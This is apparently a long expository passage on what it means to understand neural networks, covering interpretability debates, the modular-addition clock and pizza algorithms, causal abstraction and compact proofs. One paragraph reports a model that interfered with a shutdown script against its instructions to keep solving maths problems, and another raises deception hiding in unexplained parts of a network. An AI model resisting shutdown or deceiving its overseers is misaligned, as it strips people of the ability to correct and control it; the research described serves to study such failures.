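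The semantic view of theories, which Patrick Suppes and Bas van Fraassen helped to develop, challenges Derman more directly. On this view a theory *is* a family of models. Dirac's theory would be the collection of all structures that satisfy his equation, such as an electron in a uniform field or an electron bound to a proton. These are models in the logician's sense, like the triangle that satisfies an axiom about points and lines, so the view does not by itself turn theories into comparisons. Ronald Giere's version comes closer to that, because he held that scientists claim only that a structure is *similar* to a real system in certain respects and to certain degrees.

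Giere's version removes one of Derman's distinctions, since it leaves a gap between any theory and its object. It keeps the other, which is that a model relies on comparison with something already understood and a theory does not. Someone who estimates the price of a Park Avenue apartment from the price in Battery Park City already knows the Battery Park City price. Nobody knew the structures of Dirac's theory before he wrote down the equation, so physicists could not have borrowed their understanding of the electron from them. Derman can still say that the content of the equation involves no comparison, however philosophers decide the equation relates to electrons.

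### Can a theory do without borrowed words?

Derman's own view of language seems to count against him here. If words form a tower of metaphors, the words of physics are part of it too. "Field" comes from farming, "charge" once meant a load, and "spin" comes from tops and wheels.

Where a word comes from matters less than what people infer from it. If a physicist reasoned about "spin" from a turning ball, she would get *g* = 1, but she calculates from the equation and gets 2. Part of the old meaning is still literally true. If a magnetic field flips the spins in a hanging iron rod, the rod begins to turn, because the total angular momentum has to stay the same. Physicists know this from experiments on iron, so their understanding no longer depends on the comparison with a ball.

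The symbols of an equation still need a connection to something people can observe. For *g*, this is the ratio of two frequencies, so people know what to measure without having to compare an electron to anything else. Derman's "push" and "down" play a similar part in ordinary language, so his tower may be compatible with his view of theories. But readers must have learned something else before they can understand any theory.

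### A weaker standard

"Absolute" asks for too much, since neither of Derman's best examples is identical with its subject, and physicists expect to revise the Standard Model. A weaker standard, which is this text's own proposal and not Derman's, keeps what was right in his distinction. A theory is self-standing if it meets three conditions:

- It explains its subject in its own terms, so that deleting every comparison leaves the explanation intact.
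- Its claims follow from principles that its users have stated.
- It comes with an account of where it stops holding.

The third condition implies that the theory holds within that limit, which only evidence can show. The limit can come from outside the theory. Maxwell's equations meet the standard today because physicists know from quantum electrodynamics when they fail, but they did not meet it in 1865. Dirac's equation is in the same position. The Standard Model meets the third condition only in part, because physicists can estimate how its errors would grow with energy but do not know at what energy they become large.

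Black-Scholes meets the second condition, and its list of assumptions partly meets the third. It fails the first because it values an option using the price of another asset. Spinoza's account of the emotions meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it doesn't indicate which people or feelings it might get wrong. The same conditions apply to any proposed theory of neural networks.

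## What is left to understand in a neural network whose every weight is known?

A physicist has to find out by experiment what an electron does, but a researcher studying a neural network can look up every number in it and rerun it as often as she likes. People openly disagree about whether that leaves anything to understand, and the disagreement became unusually blunt in 2026.

### The level between the task and the arithmetic

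Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that neural networks are not mysterious. People know how a network is put together because they designed and built it, and they know what it is for and which function it is meant to approximate. Guest and colleagues suggest that anyone who understands one unit already understands the mechanism of thousands. Physicists don't call a double pendulum a black box, even though nobody can predict its motion for long. Guest and colleagues concede that people do not understand the data stored in a network, but they think claims of a deeper ignorance mostly help companies to sell AI "through mystification".

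The 2025 paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Anthropic researchers who say they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see.

Critics of Guest and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels to locate the gap. The computational level is the task a system performs. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and the way it represents information. The implementation level is the physical parts or, for a network, the weights and the arithmetic.

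An old-fashioned chess program has the task of choosing good moves, and its implementation is machine code. Its algorithm might be to try out every line of play three moves deep. An opponent who knows this can set a trap that takes four moves to close. Knowing only that the program plays chess would not reveal this weakness, and finding it in the machine code would take a long time. The opponent could also ask the programmer, who chose the depth. The makers of a trained chess network could not tell her its algorithm, because they supplied positions and good moves and left it to training whether the network would memorise, calculate or do something else.

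The argument from single units fails even for the tiny task described earlier, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with inputs *a* and *b* computes max(0, *pa* + *qb* + *c*), where *p* and *q* are weights and *c* is a constant. To output 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs *p* + *c* = 1 and *q* + *c* = 1. The sum for (1, 1) is therefore 2 − *c*, which must be zero or less, so *c* must be at least 2. But the input (0, 0) requires *c* to be zero or less. So no single unit can do the task, although two units can do it in at least two ways, and someone could understand a single unit perfectly without suspecting either fact.

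Besides the data, we still need to understand the procedure a network uses. The two small networks described earlier reproduce the same four cases by different procedures. Even someone who thinks of a network as a kind of database can ask how it stores its contents.

Part of the disagreement is about the term "black box." Thompson points out that a system is a black box only relative to what someone wants to know. A network is transparent to someone who wants to know the exact function it computes, but may be opaque to someone who wants to know the procedure. Guest and colleagues are right about the task and the arithmetic. But whether a chess network looks ahead, and how far, is a question of fact, and knowing the task and the arithmetic doesn't answer it.

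### A chip that engineers already understood

If the algorithm is the missing part, enough data might reveal it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this idea on a machine that engineers understand at every level, a processor from the family that ran the Apple I and the Atari games console. A simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, or electronic switches, gave them the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

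They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers (small stores for numbers). The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 none of the games would start. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped only one or two games. The transistors perform simple operations that any program can use. If Donkey Kong happened to be the only game that subtracted one number from another as it started, removing a transistor needed for subtraction would stop only Donkey Kong, and a careless investigator might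 conclude that the transistor was specific to that game.

Their other methods gave a mixture of truths, errors and by-products:

| Method | Finding | Comparison with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", one of which stores the chip's state | The groups do differ in function, but there is only one physical type |
| Compare activity with the screen | A few transistors closely follow the brightness of the latest pixel | The ones examined have no direct connection with brightness |
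| Measure average activity in regions | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it does not affect them | The first half is true and the second is false |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

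Nothing in the table describes the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. More data could not have helped, since Jonas and Kording already had all of it. They think the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as an addition, at every step. They also think someone who already understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to one part of the chip might be able to search for an adder. In both cases, the investigator needs a guess about the algorithm before designing the experiment.

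The lesson carries over to networks only in part. Researchers can not only remove pieces of a network but also copy an activation from one input into another, as in the small example earlier, and see what changes. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes networks with many separate clusters of components that all do the same thing, and others in which the remaining components took over when researchers switched one part off. In such networks, a part can contribute to the output and still seem dispensable. Researchers also have no design document to check their answer against, and training may not have produced anything as orderly as a chip.

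### Understanding the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, propose that, for now at least, people best understand a network through the rules that produced it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies how the units connect, how to measure error and how to adjust the weights. Students learn these rules in a course and then use them to build new networks. A person who had only the trained network's millions of weights could do little except run the network on the task it already performs.

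Their argument turns on whether a short description exists at all. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, they estimate 800 moves with about 100 reasonable choices each, which makes

100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games.

A rule that eliminated half of 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. People have long tried to distil Go into books, without much success. Object recognition may be just as hard to distil, because the world is full of facts that can't be derived from simpler ones. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them. A network with knowledge of balloons has to store such facts somewhere.

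Lillicrap and Kording argue that a brain doing complicated tasks can't be summarized by a few quantities, as a gas can be by its pressure and temperature. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces that go back to the animal's birth. The units of a trained network seem to be much like brain cells in this respect, since each has its own weights.

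The recipe gives understanding if the test is whether a person can say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who knows it can often say what would follow from more data or a different measure of error, but not what this particular network would do if one activation changed. Training from different starting weights could produce either of the small networks above, and the recipe would be identical. Thompson also objects that compactness depends on what people find easy to use, which changes as they develop new tools, and the true explanation may simply be complicated.

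Lillicrap and Kording do not rule out a short account of trained networks. They say a good intermediate language would count as one and would let people write a program for playing Go or recognising images directly, without any training, but nobody had such a language in 2019.

### Learning about the world from an opaque network

Emily Sullivan argues that a scientist who uses a network to study cancer or the weather need not care how it works. Suppose a climate program has to compute factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The programmer can multiply upwards, multiply downwards or look the answer up in a table. The climate scientist only has to know that the answer is right. Sullivan thinks much of our ignorance about networks is equally harmless, because scientists know how they trained and tested a network and have rough ways to see which parts of an input affect its output. In her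 view, the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the network to the thing they want to understand.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that a network is not much like a program that computes factorials. A programmer can check that program against a one-line rule, but nobody has such a rule for reading handwritten digits. One standard collection has labels for 70,000 digit images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. Rough methods for looking inside the network are not much help either. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output, but it covers only that image and small changes to it. AI Frontiers cites a finding that some of these maps barely change when researchers set layers of the network to random values.

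Räz and Beisbart's main objection concerns the word "understanding". Sullivan argues that networks can provide accurate predictions, possible accounts of how something comes about, and leads for further research. Räz and Beisbart accept this, and agree that networks can improve a person's grasp of a whole subject. But they deny that this is enough to understand *why* something happens, which requires something close to the actual explanation. A network can predict well for the wrong reasons. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often than the others because doctors treated them more intensively. A system that learned this pattern would rate them as low risk and might recommend sending them home.

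Sullivan could answer that this is link uncertainty, since the fault lies in the connection between asthma and survival. But a doctor can't question that connection until she discovers that the system relies on it, which requires knowing something about the system. Räz and Beisbart conclude that the two kinds of ignorance cannot be separated, and the example supports this. They add that nobody fully understands why networks work on new cases at all. When researchers randomly shuffled the labels on training images, networks memorised them. The same networks could presumably have memorised the correct labels, yet after training on those they did well on new images.

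Sullivan's view is strongest where scientists have other ways to check a result. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) builds on her work and attributes the understanding that astronomers gain from machine learning to the existing, transparent modelling around it. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner deny that neuroscientists who use networks must give up understanding to get prediction. The hospital has fewer such checks, and it wants to rely on the prediction itself for patients who differ from those in its records.

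### How much of the algorithm does anyone need?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical definition for people who have to rely on a network. They understand its decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Knowing the mechanisms is useful because networks often succeed by methods that people would not guess. Some image networks identify elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others identify a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it, which tests using only anglers' photographs would not reveal.

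The definition's demand for prediction on every possible input is enormous, while its practical goal can be as modest as one likes. The definition also has a loophole, because a patient clerk with a list of the weights could predict any output by doing the arithmetic. She would be no better off than the student who can only put numbers into the gas formula, and neither would meet de Regt's demand for intelligibility.

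Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has moved from the first half of the definition towards the second. He once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but changed his view partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he described the field as one useful tool among several and gave it a high chance of mattering a fair amount. He compares the work to biology, which has few elegant laws but achieves a great deal.

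One of his team's investigations shows that a useful explanation may not require examining a network's activations. A network that was working through some maths problems had interfered with a script that would shut it down, even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The team instead read the reasoning that the network wrote out before acting, and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems, although its behaviour had looked like a drive for self-preservation. When they changed the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance disappeared.

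Wiblin raised the worry with Nanda that even if researchers understand 90 per cent of a network, deception could be in the other 10. Nanda agrees that interpretability can't give certainty, but he expects no other safety method to give it either and wants to combine several. People with more ambitious aims can reasonably answer that an explanation of the usual cases gives no assurance about a rare and catastrophic failure. Sharkey and colleagues also have a scientific reason for ambition. Networks can predict the structure of a protein from its sequence, which no human can do, so they may contain knowledge that biologists lack. To extract it, biologists would need to understand the networks' representations, and a tool that only detects bad behaviour would not help them. The ambition is not obviously hopeless, either. Despite their doubts, Lillicrap and Kording think that a network must be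 far easier to understand than a brain, because researchers have all the information and can run any experiment they want.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers in May 2025 that the search for mechanisms is a mistake. The weights of an advanced network fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such a short description captured what the network does, they say, nobody would have needed such a large network. A shorter description has to leave things out, starting with the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

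The argument from size is weaker than it seems, because an account of one aspect of a large system can leave out most of the detail. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a formula with a handful of quantities gives its pressure without specifying where each molecule is. An account of how a network adds two numbers can also be short, even if no short account covers everything the network does. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Physicists can explain why the positions of the molecules don't affect the pressure, but nobody has a comparable argument that the details left out of an account of a network don't affect its behaviour on a strange input.

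Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past failures in the field. In 2021, researchers found that a unit in the language network BERT responded to a clear pattern in one collection of sentences, but the pattern vanished when they used another. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units behind one ability of a network with 70 billion weights, and those units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. These failures are good evidence that researchers have accepted descriptions too early. They are weaker evidence that there was no mechanism to describe, since wider tests exposed the faulty descriptions in both cases and could have done so sooner.

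Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many units and then strengthen or suppress them to change what the network does. They compare this with meteorology, which does not track every molecule of air. But meteorologists can ignore the molecules because they have laws for pressure, heat and flow, and know a good deal about when those laws hold. Hendrycks and Hiscott offer no such laws for networks, so an engineer who suppresses a pattern still has to check in each case what else has changed.

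## What does it take to show that a network runs a particular algorithm?

In the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, researchers trusted a description before they had tested it widely. It is easiest to judge how much testing is enough when the network is small and the task has exact answers. The best-studied case is modular addition, and researchers still disagree about part of it.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network is a small transformer, the design behind most language networks. Its attention heads combine information about the two numbers, and a layer of 512 units then processes the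 result.

At first the network got the training pairs right and failed on the others, as if it had memorised a list. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking". A memorised list can't supply answers that aren't on it, so the network must have learned some procedure.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

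The procedure that Nanda and colleagues propose works like a clock face. Take addition modulo 12, where each number *n* sits at an angle of 30*n* degrees, and let the sum be 9 + 5. The network would represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

- 9 is at *A* = 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1.
- 5 is at *B* = 150°, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5.

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

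cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = 0.866 + 0 = 0.866.

That is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock, and 14 does leave a remainder of 2. To read off the answer, the network gives every candidate, at angle *C*, the score

cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C* = cos(*A* + *B* − *C*).

The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

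With all 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's 1. The network Nanda and colleagues studied uses five circles. On one of them, each number is 14/113 of a turn, or 44.6°, further round than the number before it. Eight such steps make 356.8°, almost a full turn, so an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on this circle. On the other four, where the steps are 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn, the same answer scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five circles count equally, it scores 1.4 in total, while the right answer scores 5.

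### Evidence from weights, activations and removals

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights. If the network places numbers on circles, the weights that encode each number should rise and fall regularly as the numbers increase. These weights could have contained waves of 56 frequencies, but only six were noticeable, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that turn the units' activations into scores were even more regular. A cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies reproduced them with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent.

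The network might not have used the regular patterns in its weights to produce its answers, so the next step was to examine its activations. Each of the ten waves corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the network follows the proposed procedure, the activations along that direction should match the cosine or sine of a combined angle. This prediction accounted for between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variation along each direction. A formula with five adjustable numbers accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores.

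Nanda and colleagues showed that the answers depend on these waves by removing parts of the network's scores and activations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions from the activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

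The account also explained the network's sudden improvement on unseen pairs, which Nanda and colleagues had not used to find it. They followed the five frequencies through training and saw the new procedure develop between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. The improvement came afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

All this is strong evidence about what enters and leaves the layer of 512 units, but weaker evidence about what happens inside it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that the earlier work still treated this layer as a black box, because it did not show how the units turn two separate angles into one.

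### Clock or pizza?

The trigonometric identities multiply cosines and sines, and researchers attributed this multiplication to the attention heads. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention so that both input numbers always contributed equally, which left it able to add but not to multiply. The network still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly.

Zhong and colleagues named the original procedure the "clock" and proposed another, the "pizza", for the network with fixed attention. The pizza procedure averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour face, 9 + 5 and 0 + 2 both equal 2 modulo 12. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7 o'clock, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies towards 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line from 1 to 7, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network only has to identify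 the line nearest the midpoint, which is like identifying the slice of pizza an olive is on.

Opposite numbers are a weakness of this method. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. The pizza procedure's score contains a factor that shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle:

|cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*).

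For 9 and 5 the factor is 0.5, and for opposite numbers it is zero. The clock's score doesn't include this factor, so the two procedures produce different patterns of scores.

| Measure | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the scores' response to changes in each input | 99% | 33% |
| Independence of the right answer's score from the distance between inputs (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
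| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The most convincing test used a single circle from the network with fixed attention. Its accuracy fell to zero when the inputs were certain distances apart, as the pizza account predicts. Correctly predicting a network's mistakes is a harder test for an account than reproducing only the network's right answers. The pizza formula also explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from that circle, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

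But Yip and colleagues found that the full scores alone can be misleading. In their network with fixed attention, the clock formula fitted the full scores better, with an R² (a measure of fit whose maximum is 1) of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula. They traced this to small extra waves at twice the main frequencies, which help with nearly opposite numbers. When they isolated the part of the computation responsible for the pizza pattern, the pizza formula fitted it better, with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the clock formula.

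Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of the attention gradually and saw networks shift from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern. Only 34 per cent of their successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all. Others used lines or twisted curves in three dimensions, which the researchers left for later study. Even a perfect analysis of one network would therefore not have shown how the others add.

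### One scheme for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza, two procedures for modular addition, are versions of a single scheme. This would support the hope that similar networks learn similar things, which the discovery of two procedures for one easy task had weakened. The scheme resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3, and 4 when divided by 5, must be 14.

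A prime number such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but something similar is possible. A unit that follows a wave of one frequency responds to a group of answers close together on that frequency's circle. Another frequency puts the numbers in a different order round its circle, so the right answer has different neighbours there, and several frequencies together single it out.

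A scheme can cover every case because it has hardly any content. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" covers both the clock and the pizza. McCracken and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. For addition modulo 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer will score at most nine-tenths as much as the right one. For addition modulo 12,769, which is 113 squared, eight are enough. In networks trained with many different moduli, the number of frequencies grew about this slowly with the modulus. They say they don't know why some simpler networks instead use every available frequency.

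In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much of the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then questioned whether the clock exists in trained networks. They downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock, grouped its units by frequency and examined the inputs to one group. The inputs filled a disc, as the pizza account predicts, rather than the circle they would form if attention had already added the angles. Two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of their variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result with learned and with fixed attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

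Zhong and colleagues measured real differences between the two networks. Whether the networks run different algorithms depends on how much detail belongs to an algorithm, and further measurement won't settle that. Most of Nanda's evidence still holds, because the layer of units still outputs the cosine and sine of a combined angle. But the claim that attention has already combined the angles before the units receive them is doubtful. Later papers have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits the 2025 scheme with unifying all known algorithms for the task, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as a clock.

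In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also studied the individual units, using a simpler network, without attention, that adds modulo 23. Each of its 512 units follows a wave of one frequency and gives only a noisy signal about the answer. But the waves of units with the same frequency start at points spread evenly round the circle, so when the network adds up their signals, most of the noise cancels and the right answer stands out. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but their proof doesn't depend on the comparison.

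### Swapping values between runs

These studies used tests designed for addition, but causal abstraction offers a general test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a researcher thinks it first computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. She also thinks that a particular group of activations holds *S*. She runs the network on 1, 2, 3, for which the output is 6, and on 4, 5, 7, for which *S* is 9. If the algorithm used the *S* from the second run in the first, it would output 9 + 3 = 12. She now copies the group of activations from the second run into the first. There are several possible results:

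| What the activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| *x* + *y*, as she thinks | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. She repeats it with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. This test is much stricter than comparing normal outputs, because those are the same no matter what order the network adds the numbers in.

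In a large network, the value of *S* may be spread over a whole layer rather than held in a single group of units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, handles this case by letting a researcher translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap the value of one coordinate, and translate back. The result then depends on which translations she allows.

### What philosophers ask of such explanations

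The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook think people who study networks should adopt discovery strategies from the life sciences. A biologist who wants to know how a cell releases energy breaks the process into steps, looks for the part that performs each step, and disturbs that part to see what changes. If the result surprises her, she may have to revise her lists of both steps and parts. Similarly, in the work on addition, researchers began with a step in which attention performs multiplication, and came to doubt that step when they looked for the part that performs it.

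Iwan Williams and colleagues point out that researchers must first choose how to divide a network into parts. The layers and units its designers used may not be the parts that matter for an explanation. In the addition networks, the useful part was a group of units with the same frequency, such as the 44 units that Nanda and colleagues assigned to one of the five circles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found their disc by examining all the units in such a group together.

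Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the bolder claim that trained networks *contain* explanations, which researchers can extract. If so, there is a fact about which explanation a network contains, and a proposed explanation can be more or less faithful to it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field more modestly, as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. A text can have several good translations, so this definition leaves room for more than one correct account of a network.

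### A rock that runs every program

Some philosophers have argued that it is far too easy to find an algorithm in a physical object. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple type. For example, a program might go from "on" to "off" and back to "on". A rock is never in exactly the same state twice, so one can label its state at noon "on", its state a minute later "off", and its state a minute after that "on". Under these labels, the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because some pattern among its molecules must have the right structure.

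A common reply is that running a program also involves what *would* have happened with other inputs, while the labels for the rock cover only what did happen. Interchange interventions seem to meet this requirement, since they test what a network does in situations that no normal input produces.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that passing an activation-swapping test isn't enough to establish that a network runs a particular algorithm. Under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly on this test if the researcher may translate activations in any way, because the translation can carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's value at that step, and, after the swap, find activations that make the network give the algorithm's output.

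This also happens in practice. The paper reports tests on two tasks. One is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The other is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to". Flexible translations achieved nearly perfect scores even for untrained networks with random weights.

The proof requires every input to produce a different pattern of activations in each layer. The small network described earlier doesn't meet this condition, because its middle units, h₁ and h₂, have the values 1 and 0 both when only *a* is on and when only *b* is on. No translation, however flexible, can recover from these values which input was on, so at least some algorithms fail to match. Large networks, with thousands of finely graded activations per layer, probably lose much less information.

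### Several explanations of one network

Even with simple translations, one network can match several algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes two ways of searching for an explanation. Researchers can find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and then interpret it, or they can start with an algorithm and look for a part of the network that might run it. In the paper's experiments, the first method found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The second found several algorithms that matched one network, and one algorithm matched different parts of it.

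The small network with h₁ and h₂ shows how this can happen. Its output is h₁ − 2h₂. In one algorithm, the middle layer represents how many inputs are on and whether both are on, and the last step computes the answer from these. In another, the middle layer already represents the answer, as the combined quantity h₁ − 2h₂, and the last step only copies it.

Both pass an interchange test with the input 1, 1, for which h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and values taken from the input 1, 0:

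- On the first account, we replace "both are on" by setting h₂ to 0. This is the intervention described earlier, which raised the output to 2, as the algorithm predicts.
- On the second account, we replace the stored answer, which is 0, with 1. We have to change h₁ and h₂ so that h₁ − 2h₂ becomes 1, but leave the rest of the layer's information, 2h₁ + h₂, at 5. This gives h₁ = 2.2 and h₂ = 0.6. The algorithm predicts 1, and the network outputs 2.2 − 1.2 = 1.

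The two accounts differ on whether the network has determined the answer by the middle layer. Neither needs a codebook, since the quantities are simple sums. No normal input produces either set of swapped values, so we can't dismiss only one account on the grounds that its swap creates an unnatural state.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that these are two correct descriptions of one computation, covering different parts of it or giving different levels of detail. That is plausible here, and McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza the same way. The reply would not help if two accounts passed the same tests but made incompatible claims about the same part of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that researchers could then ask only that an explanation help them predict or control the network, or require it to meet several different criteria at once. Someone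 who only wants to control the network may not mind having two explanations that work equally well, but someone who wants to know what it does would still have to find out which is correct.

### Limits on the translation, and new predictions

Researchers often rule out codebooks by allowing only linear translations, which add up activations with fixed weights and so can't act as lookup tables. Nanda's ten directions are linear, so the case for the addition procedure doesn't depend on a complicated translation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends this restriction when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant quantities as directions. If it stores them differently, a linear translation may miss an algorithm that the network does run. The restriction also leaves some of the rivals, because both translations of the network with h₁ and h₂ are linear.

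Another reply is to require that a match also hold on new inputs, where a translation that had only memorised its examples should fail. But the flexible translations in that paper also worked on inputs that had not been used to fit them, and the paper leaves open why. It may be better to require predictions of a different kind. The pizza account predicted where a network would make mistakes if researchers left it with only one circle, and the approximate remainder scheme predicted how the number of frequencies grows. A codebook that only matches algorithm steps to activations gives no reason to expect either result.

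A third reply is to measure the length of the whole explanation, including the translation. A codebook that has to contain the algorithm doesn't make the explanation any shorter. Neither do the rock's labels, because they have to list every step of the program. By contrast, five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry replace a table of 12,769 sums and most of the detail in the weights, with a small error.

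### Proofs as a test of explanations

Some researchers measure this saving by trying to prove how well a network performs. The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible input, which requires no understanding but soon becomes impractical. A good explanation of the network should allow a shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on small networks that find the largest of several numbers, and found that the accuracy a short proof can guarantee is a useful measure of how good the underlying explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together.

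One version of the proof uses the explanation to build an idealised network, then compares its scores with those of the real network. Suppose the idealised network scores the right answer at least 4 points above any other, and the gap between any two scores differs by at most 3 points between the two networks. The real network must then score the right answer at least 1 point above any other. If the gap could differ by 5 points, the proof would fail, even though the real network might still give the right answer. Any behaviour the explanation leaves out increases the possible difference.

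Proofs of this type exposed a problem in a dispute about networks that combine shuffles. Doing one shuffle of five cards and then another is equivalent to doing a single third shuffle, and a network can learn to predict the third from the first two. Unlike in addition, the order matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had reproduced Nanda's result for addition modulo 113 in a more general framework. According to McCracken and colleagues, this line of work extended the addition procedure to shuffles by treating each shuffle as a mathematical operation that a network can combine with another, as it combines rotations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then analyzed networks trained under the same conditions and found that their units seemed to respond instead to families of shuffles called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place.

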